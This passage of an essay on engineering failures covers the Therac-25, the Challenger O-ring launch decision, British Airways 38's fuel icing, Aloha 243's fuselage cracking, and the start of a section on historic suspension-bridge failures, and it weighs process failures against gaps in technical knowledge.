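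She criticizes numerical risk assessment most harshly. She writes that in every software accident she had studied, somebody had used a calculated probability to convince decision-makers that the accident could not happen. This evidence comes only from accidents, so it doesn't show how often such calculations preceded years of safe operation. The claim about Hamilton is easier to condemn, because AECL gave a precise figure for the improvement without having established the cause of the accident.

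### Old knowledge in a new trade

Programmers knew about race conditions well before the Therac-25 accidents. Lamport (2015), in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, traces the field to a 1965 paper in which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra posed the problem of preventing concurrent processes from interfering with each other. Astarte (2023), in *From Monitors to Monitors*, finds that programmers were dealing with the problem even earlier and knew that a program could behave unpredictably if one process relied on a variable that another had changed. By the mid-1960s IBM's System/360 computers had an instruction called "test and set", which checks a variable and changes it in one indivisible step.

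The Therac-25 software evolved from a program dating from 1972. Leveson and Turner found that the software's tasks shared memory with no real synchronization, and that testing a variable and setting it were separate operations, so another task could run between them. Dijkstra and others had described this danger years before.

A programmer who knows about race conditions can still miss one. Lamport recalls that the second algorithm published for Dijkstra's problem was wrong, and says that experts still publish incorrect ones. At Tyler, an indivisible instruction would not have been enough, because the data-entry routine also had to detect changes made to the prescription after it had been read. But anyone familiar with this literature would have been reluctant to make such a program a patient's only protection.

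Medical-device makers may well have been unfamiliar with the principles of software engineering and system safety. In 1985 Frank Houston of the FDA complained that much life-critical software came from small firms that resisted these principles or knew nothing about them. AECL was not a small firm, but its programming seems to fit his description. To that extent, the accidents involved existing knowledge that the company had not absorbed.

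The rest was a process failure, and I think the larger part.

Accelerator manufacturers already knew that the X-ray current was dangerous without the filter, and AECL had kept the interlocks against it in the Therac-20. AECL could have kept them in the Therac-25, and told the Yakima hospital about the Hamilton accident, without any theory of concurrency.

It is impossible to say whether the programmer knew about race conditions. He left AECL in 1986, and none of the employees questioned in one lawsuit could describe his education or experience. The parties settled before the lawyers could question him.

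## Challenger, 1986

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission, found that hot gas had leaked through a joint in the right booster rocket. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters had recommended against it because they thought cold weather might stop the joint from sealing.

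The causes of the Challenger accident were largely organizational. Managers overruled engineers who opposed the launch, so the accident has become the standard example of an organization ignoring physics that its engineers understood. The engineers understood less of the physics than this account implies, because they could not say how likely the booster joint was to fail at the temperature forecast for the launch.

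### A joint that opened under pressure

Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, made the solid-fuel boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. The company shipped each motor in four segments. Engineers called the joints between segments *field joints* because crews assembled them at the launch site. A shuttle had six, three on each booster.

In each field joint, the *tang*, the bottom rim of the upper segment, fitted into the *clevis*, a U-shaped channel around the top of the lower segment. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in grooves in the clevis and closed the gap between it and the tang. The secondary ring backed up the primary. Putty on the inside of the joint kept the flame away from both rings.

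The rings needed the rocket's own pressure to seal. At ignition, hot gas pushed on the putty, and the putty compressed the air in front of the primary ring. The air then drove the ring into the gap. But the same pressure also bent the steel, moving the tang and the inner wall of the clevis apart, an effect engineers called *joint rotation*. In the joint that failed, the gap at the primary ring could widen by up to 0.029 inches. It widened fastest between 200 and 300 milliseconds after ignition and stopped widening at about 600. Ideally, the ring was in place within the first 100 to 200 milliseconds, before the gap had opened much.

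Cold hindered the O-ring seal in two ways. Compressed rubber springs back slowly when cold, and the Commission found that an O-ring at 75°F recovered its shape five times as readily as one at 30°F. A cold ring might therefore lose contact with the tang as the gap opened. A tightly compressed ring also filled its groove, leaving no space on the pressurized side for gas to get in and push it. Unlike a warm ring, which soon sprang back and made room, a cold one stayed compressed.

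Because of this second effect, a tight joint could seal less reliably than a loose one. In small-scale tests after the accident, rings with an initial gap of 0.020 inches usually sealed even at 25°F. With a gap of 0.004 inches, they failed at 25°F and did not seal consistently below 55°F. The average gap in Challenger's failed joint was probably 0.004 inches.

The air temperature at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier launch. Investigators estimated the coldest part of the failed joint at 28°F, give or take five degrees. Another of their tables gives 31°F, which later analyses have generally used. Cameras recorded smoke at the joint less than a second after ignition and a flame at about 58 seconds. The leak then weakened or burned through the external fuel tank.

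### Damage becomes acceptable

Thiokol had based the joint on the one in the Titan III, a very reliable Air Force rocket. The Titan joint had one O-ring, and tightly fitting insulation shielded the ring from most of the pressure. Thiokol added a second ring as a backup, but this required a longer tang, which bent more easily.

In 1977 Thiokol filled a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The joint opened by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol's engineers had calculated that it would close under pressure. Thiokol did not expect this to cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that October that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable". In 1978 and 1979 he drafted two memos for his branch chief to sign, the first of which warned of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply. When Ray visited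 an O-ring manufacturer in 1979, its staff said the gap was larger than any in their experience and suggested considering a different kind of seal.

By the end of 1982, Marshall's managers had accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had rotated. They reclassified the joint as "Criticality 1", meaning that a single failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983. Several managers still believed that the joint had a working backup in all but the worst cases.

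Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the O-rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, it eroded one of them to a depth of 0.053 inches. When the damage recurred in 1984, Thiokol calculated that such erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing. NASA accepted this margin of about five percent and kept flying.

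The flight of January 24, 1985 followed an exceptionally cold spell in Florida, and the O-rings were at about 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, inspected the boosters and found that gas had blown past the primary ring in two field joints and blackened the grease behind it. This *blow-by*, as engineers called it, worried him more than erosion alone, because gas flowing past a ring that has not yet sealed wears it away much faster. Thiokol told Marshall that cold had made blow-by more likely, but described the condition as "not desirable" but "acceptable". In NASA's review before the next flight, Thiokol's analysis took up 18 pages at one level and a single page at the top level, and that page did not mention temperature.

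Thiokol then tested the rubber by squeezing O-rings between metal plates and moving the plates apart about as fast as a joint opened. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact, and at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

That June they took apart a booster from an April flight and found that the primary ring in its nozzle joint, a different joint near the bottom of the motor, had never sealed. Gas had eroded the ring by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had also reached the secondary ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a *launch constraint*, a formal requirement to deal with a problem before flying. He then waived it for six consecutive flights and again for Challenger.

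Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, on July 31 that the same failure in a field joint could cost lives. In August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters on the whole history of the problem and advised that it was safe to keep flying while they worked on a repair. Thiokol set up a task force, but in October one of its members, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. In December, with the problem still unsolved, the company asked NASA to mark it as closed. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission that he did so because he was asked to.

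### The evening of January 27

On the afternoon before the launch, Ebeling heard a forecast of temperatures as low as 18°F overnight and called Thiokol's engineers together. That evening they presented their concerns by teleconference to Marshall officials in Alabama and at the launch site in Florida. Lund recommended that NASA not launch below 53°F, the lowest temperature at which the rings had flown.

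According to testimony before the Commission, somebody then asked Boisjoly to quantify his concerns. He said he had no data to do so but that the conditions were "away from goodness". Somebody else pointed out that the October 1985 flight had also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had left much more soot and that the soot was blacker. Mulloy argued that the primary ring would still seal and that nothing in Thiokol's data changed the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

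Thiokol asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Its managers discussed tests in which O-rings had sealed even with 0.125 inches cut out of them. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against the launch again, with a sketch and photographs, until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, the senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects, had decided not to take the matter to the program managers above him.

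Lund later said he hadn't noticed the roles switch. The company normally had to show that its booster was ready to fly, but that evening it tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that such a proof would have been wrong for most of the joints, because five of the six held.

### The flights without damage

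The participants had compared temperatures only for the flights that came back with damaged O-rings. The table covers all 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered, using the temperatures and field-joint damage that the Commission listed.

| Joint temperature | Flights with damage | Flights without damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 59°F | 3 | 0 |
| 60 to 69°F | 1 | 6 |
| 70 to 79°F | 3 | 8 |
| 80°F and above | 0 | 2 |

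Together, the middle and right-hand columns show that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 at 66°F or above. The middle column alone shows no clear trend, with as many damaged flights at 70–79°F as at 50–59°F. But most launches took place in warm weather, so a few damaged flights at those temperatures meant little.

The leak check was a competing explanation for the damage. Before each launch, technicians tested the rings by forcing air between them, and from early 1984 they raised the pressure in the field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, because putty could hide a leak at lower pressures. The air blew holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas jetted through them onto the primary ring. Field joints showed damage on one of the first nine flights and six of the next fifteen, so it was reasonable to blame the leak check. But temperature still mattered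 among those fifteen flights, since all four cold ones had damage, compared with only two of the eleven warm ones.

The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley did the analysis properly in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), an article whose introduction the University of Waterloo has used to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event depends on something else. If *p* is the probability of damage and *T* is the temperature, the model has the form

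log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

and the flight records determine *a* and *b*. The quantity *p* / (1 − *p*) is the odds of damage, and if *b* is negative, each degree of cooling multiplies those odds by the same factor. In one version they counted how many O-rings on a flight showed damage, and in another only whether any did. Both gave strong evidence that temperature mattered.

Damage to the O-rings did not always make a joint fail, so "Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle: Pre-Challenger Prediction of Failure" also estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure, which was at least 13 percent at 31°F and at least 2 percent at 60°F. Waiting for a warmer day could therefore have removed most of the risk. The estimate at 31°F is rather uncertain, though, because the coldest flight in the data was at 53°F and the model assumes the same relationship holds 22 degrees below that. The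 estimate also implies that a cold launch was more likely to succeed than not, so a safe flight would have been weak evidence that cold launches were safe.

After the accident, a National Research Council panel called the Committee on Shuttle Criticality Review and Hazard Analysis Audit reviewed NASA's methods. It included a trend analysis and risk assessment of the same O-rings as an example of techniques NASA could apply.

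### Could a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, thinks a better chart could have prevented the launch. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he blames the engineers' 13 charts, 12 of which did not relate temperature to damage. He drew a scatterplot of every flight, with temperature on the horizontal axis and an index of damage on the vertical axis, and claims that if the engineers had shown it, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

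Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) reply that Tufte accuses the engineers of failing to display information they did not have. They say the engineers had tried to obtain the temperatures of all the earlier flights but had not received them. They also object that Tufte's chart mixes air temperatures with O-ring temperatures, which can differ considerably. When the cold flight of January 1985 took off, the air was at 64°F and the O-rings were at 53°F. Finally, Tufte's index measures general damage rather than blow-by, which was what the engineers feared.

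Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the last point is strong. Only two earlier flights had blow-by in a field joint, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. A scatterplot of blow-by would have put one point near each end of the temperature range and drawn attention to the 75°F flight, which Marshall was using as a counterexample.

Tufte is right about the statistics. The Commission also found that a careful analysis of all the flights would have revealed the link with temperature, and that neither NASA nor Thiokol had done one. They had a year to do it after the cold flight, so the failure was not mainly the fault of a few engineers drawing charts in an afternoon. Even with the full record, someone could have answered that the coldest flight had come back safely and that 31°F was below the range of the data. Tufte's plot would have been much harder to dismiss than Boisjoly's photographs,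 but it's difficult to share his certainty about how the managers would have responded.

### Broken process or normal procedure

The Commission called the decision to launch flawed, mainly because the top shuttle managers who made it did not know about Thiokol's original recommendation, its engineers' continuing opposition or Mulloy's launch constraint. The Commission thought they would almost certainly not have launched if they had known all the facts. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the verdict was that managers there and at Thiokol had failed to prevent a predictable accident.

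Diane Vaughan, the sociologist who introduced the idea of normalization of deviance, disagreed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She argued that the managers had followed the rules rather than knowingly broken them to meet a schedule, and that the rules had allowed the danger to grow. Each time the O-rings came back with unexpected damage, engineers treated it as a possible threat, ran tests or calculations, and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. Managers then recorded the damage as an acceptable risk, and that judgment became the standard for the next flight. Waivers were an ordinary part of this procedure, since NASA had formally accepted risks in many other shuttle parts too.

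According to Vaughan, the teleconference followed the same rules. In NASA's engineering culture, arguments had to be supported with numbers, so an experienced engineer's impression of black grease did not count.

The Commission's evidence supports much of this. Headquarters received the history of the O-rings in August 1985, in enough detail, according to the Commission, to require corrective action before the next flight, but nobody grounded the shuttle. It is therefore doubtful that passing on more information would have been enough, at least before the final evening. But the managers did not follow every rule. NASA required Mulloy's launch constraint to be reported to the level above Marshall, and it never reached that level. Vaughan better explains why the shuttle was still flying with this joint in 1986, but the Commission's findings about Reinartz and Mulloy show that existing safeguards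 were not working as written.

Feynman had described something close to normalization of deviance during the inquiry. He compared the flights to "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each safe return persuaded NASA that it could lower its standards a little. In an appendix to the Commission's report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, and managers at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. NASA eventually flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68.

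He also objected to managers' claim of a safety factor of three, which they based on gas having burned about a third of the way through a ring. A safety factor ordinarily means that a part can bear more than its expected load without damage. The designers had expected no erosion, so any erosion meant that something had gone wrong.

NASA's managers had few calculations to check their optimism against. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) blames the accident partly on NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quotes Will Willoughby, the agency's former head of reliability, saying "Statistics don't count for anything". NASA preferred to do without such analysis, although its managers were still willing to estimate the risk, whereas people at the Therac-25's manufacturer had trusted a risk figure with no basis.

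### How well anyone understood the seal

By January 1986, the engineers knew that the joint opened under pressure, that cold rubber recovered slowly, and that a failure of both O-rings would destroy the shuttle. Boisjoly's explanation of how cold would delay the seal was essentially correct.

The engineers had no model that could predict how an O-ring would behave at 30°F. Thiokol's bench tests measured how the rubber sprang back, but without the gas pressure that did most of the sealing. Taken literally, the results implied that a ring at 75°F would lose contact for four times as long as the joint took to open fully, yet most flights at that temperature had come back without damage to the field joints. The erosion model had already failed badly on the nozzle joint. No one had fully appreciated that the putty could hold back the pressure, either. In one test after the accident, it held back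 the pressure for 1.9 seconds at 20°F, long after the gap would have opened completely.

A repair proposed in August 1985 shows how incomplete the engineers' understanding of the joint was. Thompson recommended thicker shims and fatter O-rings as a quick way to reduce the risk. Both would have squeezed the rings harder, and the tests after the accident suggest that this could have made the joint less likely to seal in cold weather.

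The Commission found that neither NASA nor Thiokol had fully understood how the joint sealed. More than five weeks after the accident, a chart shown at a Commission hearing still listed laboratory tests to measure the O-rings' resilience at different temperatures. Even the later small-scale tests did not accurately reproduce a real joint.

This was a larger gap in knowledge than at the Hyatt Regency, where an engineer could have found the weakness with a rough calculation. But the Challenger engineers had identified the failure mechanism and knew what they had not measured. NASA had enough reason to postpone the launch without knowing the probability of failure at 30°F, because nobody had shown the joint to be safe at that temperature.

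Whether the launch broke the boosters' temperature limit depends on whether that limit applied to the propellant or to the whole booster. Robison and colleagues say that NASA launched the boosters below their certified limit of 40°F, but the Commission put the propellant's average temperature at 57°F, 17 degrees above the specified minimum.

The Challenger accident was a process failure, but engineers also didn't fully understand the physics, partly because of that process. Boisjoly told the Commission that he and Thompson had been trying to get more data on the O-rings' resilience since October 1985.

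## Two aircraft accidents that revealed unknown behaviour

On January 17, 2008, British Airways flight 38, a Boeing 777 from Beijing, was 720 feet above the ground on its approach to London Heathrow when its right engine stopped responding to demands for more power. The left engine did the same seven seconds later. Both kept running but gave too little thrust to hold the aircraft's speed, and it hit the grass about 330 metres short of the runway. All 152 people on board survived, one with a broken leg.

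Thiokol's engineers had warned about the O-rings, but nobody had warned of this failure. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) took two years to explain it and concluded that the industry had not recognized the risk. Aloha Airlines flight 243, which lost part of its roof in 1988, also surprised aircraft engineers, but investigators mainly blamed the airline's maintenance.

### Finding a blockage that had melted

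*Report on the accident to Boeing 777-236ER, G-YMMM, at London Heathrow Airport* (Sleight and Carter, 2010) describes how the AAIB narrowed down the cause. On both engines, the fuel metering valve had opened fully, which should have let through more than 38,000 pounds of fuel an hour, but the right engine was getting about 6,000 and the left about 5,000. The engine controls had therefore worked, and something further upstream was restricting the fuel.

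The engines' high-pressure pumps had fresh damage of a kind that occurs when a pump is short of fuel. The pumps in the tanks had not registered low pressure, so the blockage had to be between the two sets of pumps. But the investigators found nothing in the pipes that could have blocked the fuel.

Investigators ruled out radio interference, air in the fuel and faulty engine controls. The fuel had not turned to wax, because that would have required a temperature of −57°C and the lowest recorded was −34°C. It contained 35 to 40 parts per million of water, about the same as in other aircraft that had flown similar routes. Ice was the most likely remaining cause, but any ice would have melted soon after the crash.

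The investigators proposed that ice had most likely blocked the *fuel oil heat exchanger*, in which hot engine oil warms the fuel flowing through a bundle of narrow tubes, and the fuel cools the oil. Engine makers rely on this component to keep ice from reaching sensitive parts further along.

### Ice that sticks and lets go

Jet fuel always contains some water. The fuel loaded at Beijing held at most about five litres of it, spread through more than 71,000 kilograms of fuel. As fuel cools, the water can freeze into tiny crystals that drift with the fuel. Between about −5°C and −20°C, which the investigators called the "sticky range", the crystals stick to pipe walls and to each other, most readily at about −12°C. In much colder fuel they hardly stick.

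Colder weather is therefore not always more dangerous, although it was for Challenger's O-rings. The flight's minimum fuel temperature was unusual, but Sleight and Carter do not count it as a cause.

Ice probably began to form early in the flight, when fuel from the centre tank, still above freezing, flowed through pipes that crossed the cold main tanks. After the engines began drawing from the main tanks, the fuel was mostly too cold for much more ice to stick. But the pipes ran through a warmer area near the engines, where the fuel along their walls may have stayed in the temperature range at which ice sticks.

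The aircraft cruised for more than eight hours at an average fuel flow of about 7,000 pounds an hour. The crew made two climbs during the cruise, using a mode that raised engine power gently for the passengers' comfort, so the flow never exceeded 8,897 pounds an hour. On the approach, the automatic throttle commanded four bursts of power, and the flow reached 12,288. The faster flow probably pulled the soft ice off the pipe walls, perhaps with help from turbulence and warmer surroundings. The ice reached the heat exchanger all at once, faster than the hot oil could melt it.

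### Testing the explanation

Boeing built a test rig with a tank of 3,520 litres of fuel and the same components as the aircraft's fuel system. In the first useful experiments, engineers injected water into cold fuel to create a "snowball" of ice crystals. As little as 25 millilitres of water could restrict the flow through the heat exchanger. But the water was about 100 times as concentrated as in the certification tests, so although the experiments showed that the exchanger could become blocked, they didn't show that ordinary fuel would produce enough ice to block it.

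The engineers then installed pipes from the crashed aircraft and ran fuel through them, aiming for a water content of 90 parts per million, the level recommended for such tests. After three hours at −12°C or −20°C, ice one to two millimetres thick lined the pipes. Twice, the ice near the engine contained about 90 millilitres of water, more than the engineers had needed in the snowball tests.

The engineers still had to show that this ice could come loose and cause a blockage. They let ice build up at a low flow and then opened a valve to increase the flow. With the valve fully open, the rig could normally deliver about 30,000 pounds of fuel an hour. The table lists the four tests in which ice restricted the flow after the engineers opened the valve.

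| Heat exchanger | Highest flow, pounds an hour | Flow afterwards | Where the ice collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without hot oil | 14,500 | 11,000 | Heat exchanger and tank pump's inlet screen |
| Without hot oil | 10,000 | 6,000 | Heat exchanger and tank pump's inlet screen |
| With hot oil | 14,900 | 11,000 | Probably the inlet screen |
| With hot oil | 19,000 | 17,000 | Heat exchanger |

Only the test in the last row reproduced the proposed cause of the accident, ice from the pipes blocking a hot heat exchanger, and the blockage was much milder than at Heathrow. Sleight and Carter say the test demonstrated the principle. The rig couldn't fully recreate the conditions before the engines lost power. Ice build-up also varied between six-hour runs with the same batch of fuel, from very little to a layer six millimetres deep along the bottom of the pipe.

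The AAIB's explanation did not fit one result from separate engine tests, in which a blockage at least 25 feet upstream of the engine mounting matched the flight data better than one at the heat exchanger. This is not a serious objection, because the tests used warm fuel and metal plates with fixed openings, which cannot behave like moving ice. Recordings from the left engine also ended too soon to confirm where its blockage was. The AAIB called the causes it identified "probable", and the evidence leaves some room for doubt.

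### A search through 175,000 flights

Boeing 777s had made thousands of other flights without losing power in this way. To find out what was different about this flight, the investigators worked with statisticians to compare it with 13,500 others, and later with about 175,000. Airlines are sensitive about releasing flight data, so the team devised a method that let other companies contribute results without handing over their recordings.

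Among 35,000 flights with Rolls-Royce engines, only the accident flight combined such low fuel flow in the cruise with such high flow on the approach and such cold fuel at that point. Two of the 142,000 flights with Pratt & Whitney engines had the same features. (In their list of findings, Sleight and Carter call the flight unique among all 175,000, which overlooks these two.)

In late November 2008, a Delta Air Lines 777 with the same type of Rolls-Royce engine was flying from Shanghai to Atlanta when its right engine lost power at 39,000 feet. The aircraft had climbed 55 minutes earlier, which raised the fuel flow from about 6,900 to 10,900 pounds an hour. The fuel was at −22°C, as in the Heathrow accident. For 23 minutes the engine did not respond to commands for more thrust. It recovered when the aircraft descended with its throttles at idle, which gave the hot oil time to melt the ice.

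The Delta flight strengthened the explanation, but about 0.3 percent of flights shared its combination of temperature and fuel flow, and the investigators could not fully explain why the others were unaffected. Ice formed on the rig apparently at random, which offers a partial explanation.

The second failure, within a year of the first, fits Downer's theory, which predicts that epistemic accidents will recur because other aircraft rely on the same false belief. By November, Boeing had already introduced temporary procedures at the AAIB's urging. If the fuel was colder than −10°C, crews had to apply full climb power for at least ten seconds in the hours before descending. If an engine failed to respond, they were to reduce it to idle for 30 seconds before trying again. Reducing to idle is sensible at 39,000 feet, but the British Airways crew had only 57 seconds between the first loss of power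 and impact, and would have been unlikely to give up their remaining thrust.

### What the certification tests left out

Regulators required the 777's fuel system to keep working with a set amount of water in the fuel, cooled to the worst temperature for icing. Boeing approved many parts because they resembled parts on earlier aircraft, and its full-scale tests did not include icing. Rolls-Royce tested the heat exchanger with about 600 parts per million of water, more than twice what the rules specified, and it passed. But the water in that test was evenly mixed into the fuel, and no test covered ice that built up for hours and then reached the heat exchanger all at once.

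The certification tests produced two small anomalies. At the start of one heat exchanger test, the pressure difference across the exchanger rose slightly. Engineers attributed this to ice coming loose from the test rig, and a repeat test was normal. In another test, flow through a tank pump fell when the fuel was below −12.2°C, which they attributed to ice on the rig's inlet screen.

The first anomaly looks very much like a small version of the Heathrow accident. It is hard to fault the certification engineers for missing this, since the AAIB's investigators also blamed their rig when ice blocked its inlet screen six times. The investigators had recordings from the accident flight to support that judgment, whereas the certification engineers had no accident to compare with their results.

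Ice in fuel was also an old problem. Researchers had been studying it since the early 1950s. In 1958 an American B-52 bomber crashed in South Dakota after ice blocked its fuel pump screens, killing three of the crew, and military air forces began using an anti-icing additive. British Airways 38 still exposed a mechanism gap, although a narrow one, because the earlier researchers had not identified ice that collects on pipe walls and suddenly breaks loose. The 777's designers had acted on what was known by heating the fuel.

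Sleight and Carter's section on organizational and management information reads "Not applicable to this investigation." The AAIB examined the airline's maintenance, the fuel and the crew's decisions, and found no cause there. It did not investigate how Boeing and Rolls-Royce had decided which tests were enough. A researcher with Leveson's interest in organizations might have wanted to know, though it is unclear what else better management would have led the companies to test for.

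The investigators did find a process failure behind the fuel leak that followed the crash. There was no fire, but about 6,750 kilograms of fuel leaked out because two shut-off valves stayed open. Damaged wiring had disabled the left one, but the right one should have closed if the pilots had operated two controls in the correct order. The airline's checklist gave one control to each pilot and did not ensure that order. The remedy needed no research, because Boeing had already published a wiring change that would have solved the problem, and regulators had given airlines until July 2010 to make it.

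To prevent another blockage, Rolls-Royce redesigned the exchanger so that the ends of its tubes were flush with the surface, and tests showed that it could cope with soft ice in fuel as cold as −44°C. European regulators made the change compulsory. The AAIB also recommended a review of the certification rules and joint research into how ice forms in fuel, builds up and comes loose.

### The roof of Aloha 243

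On April 28, 1988, about 18 feet of the upper fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 flying at 24,000 feet between two Hawaiian islands. The rush of air swept a flight attendant out of the cabin to her death. The pilots landed on Maui, and the other 94 people aboard survived, eight of them with serious injuries.

The damage began at the *lap joints*, where sheets of the aluminium skin overlapped. On early 737s, Boeing held these joints together with rivets and an epoxy glue supplied on tape. Workers had to keep the tape refrigerated until they used it. If it was too cold it gathered moisture, and if it was too warm the glue began to set early, so some joints bonded badly. Salt water got into these joints and corroded the metal, the sheets separated, and small cracks started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers call this kind of cracking *multiple site damage*.

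Boeing had designed the fuselage to survive a tear. Strips called tear straps divided the skin into ten-inch squares and were supposed to redirect a spreading crack, so that a small flap would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a crack up to 40 inches long. To test it, Boeing drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and the skin flapped open as intended.

Boeing also pressurized and depressurized half a fuselage section 150,000 times, twice the planned life of the aircraft, without producing a major crack. The Aloha aircraft had made only about 90,000 flights.

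Engineers therefore believed that no crack could grow from an undetectable size to 40 inches between inspections. This was reasonable for a single crack. On flight 243, however, a row of tiny cracks joined up, so none had to grow very far to form a tear too long for the straps to stop.

Downer uses the Aloha accident as his main example of a well-grounded belief that turned out to be false. He argues that the tests could not have exposed the error because they relied on the same assumptions. Engineers thought fuselage wear depended mainly on the number of pressurizations, so they tested a new, properly bonded section in a dry laboratory. The Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, badly bonded and constantly exposed to salt air. Testing every combination of such conditions would have taken decades and perhaps hundreds of aircraft.

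Downer also argues that the cracks became warnings only in hindsight, because experts could see them without knowing what they meant. He accepts that some readers will dispute his account of Aloha, and says he uses the case to illustrate his theory, not to prove it.

### The case against the airline

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711* instead gives the probable cause as the failure of the airline's maintenance programme to detect significant disbonding and fatigue damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*, the board's members adopted this finding by four votes to one. They also criticized Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines.

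The contributing factors listed in the NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* are the strongest evidence against Downer's reading. Before the accident, Boeing had issued an alert bulletin proposing inspections of the lap joints, but the FAA ordered inspections of only some of the joints Boeing had listed. Boeing knew of the early bonding problems but had not developed a complete permanent repair, and the FAA had not required one. The NTSB concluded that Aloha "had sufficient information regarding lap joint problems" to find and repair the damage, as quoted in *B732, en-route, Maui Hawaii, 1988*.

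A passenger saw one of the cracks as she boarded but did not mention it to the crew. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200* places the crack along the joint that later failed, between the cabin door and the edge of the jet bridge.

In a footnote, Downer reports Aloha's protest that its aircraft had complied with every relevant FAA order and that its maintenance was not unusual. He adds that American accident reports conventionally apportion blame and that the airline faced few if any sanctions. He may be right that the board was too hard on Aloha, but his claim that the warnings were recognizable only in hindsight still fails, because Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin about these particular joints.

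The NTSB's finding doesn't refute Downer either. Boeing and the FAA knew that the joints could separate and crack, but not that the cracks could link up too fast for the tear straps to stop them. Anyone who trusted the straps would have expected a missed crack to cause a loud leak and an early landing. That belief may help explain why the FAA was content to order fewer inspections, although the NTSB's findings do not establish this.

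### Why one case is clearer than the other

The two accidents differ most in whether people could have prevented them with what they already knew. An airline that followed Boeing's bulletin could have found the cracks in the 737 and repaired the joint without knowing that the cracks might join up. For British Airways 38, the investigators found no existing rule or inspection that would have prevented the icing. The fuel was normal, the aircraft was in good order, and the crew had stayed within the aircraft's limits.

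The earlier signs also differed. In a bulletin, Boeing told airlines where to look and what they might find, whereas a slight rise in pressure during a test in the 1990s gave nobody a reason to inspect a 777.

Both accidents led to new technical work. After Aloha, engineers revised their ideas about metal fatigue and tear straps, and paid more attention to how cracks grow and how much damage a structure can tolerate. But the NTSB also identified the quality of airlines' maintenance and of the FAA's supervision as safety issues. The AAIB's recommendations about the loss of power concerned only the design, testing and operation of fuel systems, and the physics of ice.

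Boeing's engineers had to find out whether ice could build up and break loose in this way at all, which suggests that the knowledge was missing. New tests after an accident do not always mean this. The National Bureau of Standards ran dozens of tests after the Hyatt Regency collapse, which was a process failure.

Aloha 243 still counts as a mechanism gap because the way the cracks joined up surprised the leading experts on aircraft structures. But a thorough inspection of the joints would probably have prevented the accident, so it is a poor example of an unavoidable one.

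## Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge: knowledge that existed but was not used

On November 7, 1940, the main span of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted in a 42-mile-an-hour wind until it broke and fell into Puget Sound. The bridge had been open for four months. London's Millennium Bridge closed on June 12, 2000, two days after it opened, because it swayed so far sideways that people held on to the railings. The only death at either bridge was that of a dog left in a car at Tacoma.

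Both bridges surprised their designers, as the ice on British Airways 38 surprised Boeing, but the bridges' problems had occurred before. Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since 1818, and crowds had made about a dozen bridges sway sideways before the Millennium Bridge opened in 2000.

### A century of storms

In August 1817 John Smith built a 260-foot footbridge over the River Tweed at Dryburgh, in Scotland, with its deck hung from straight stays. A storm blew it down the following January. According to The Happy Pontist's *Scottish Bridges* (2010), influential writers on bridges blamed the stays, and engineers rarely used them again until the second half of the twentieth century. The rebuilt bridge blew down too, according to the Scottish heritage record Canmore. In 1821 the engineer Robert Stevenson published an article on suspension bridges that, according to another Canmore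 entry, included an early description of how their decks undulate.

Storms later damaged or destroyed the Menai Bridge in Wales (1839), the bridge at La Roche-Bernard in France (1852), the Wheeling Bridge over the Ohio River (1854), and two bridges near Niagara Falls, the Lewiston-Queenston (1864) and the Niagara-Clifton (1889). *Galloping Gertie, Part 1*, in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE, says the literature of the day documented the American failures well.

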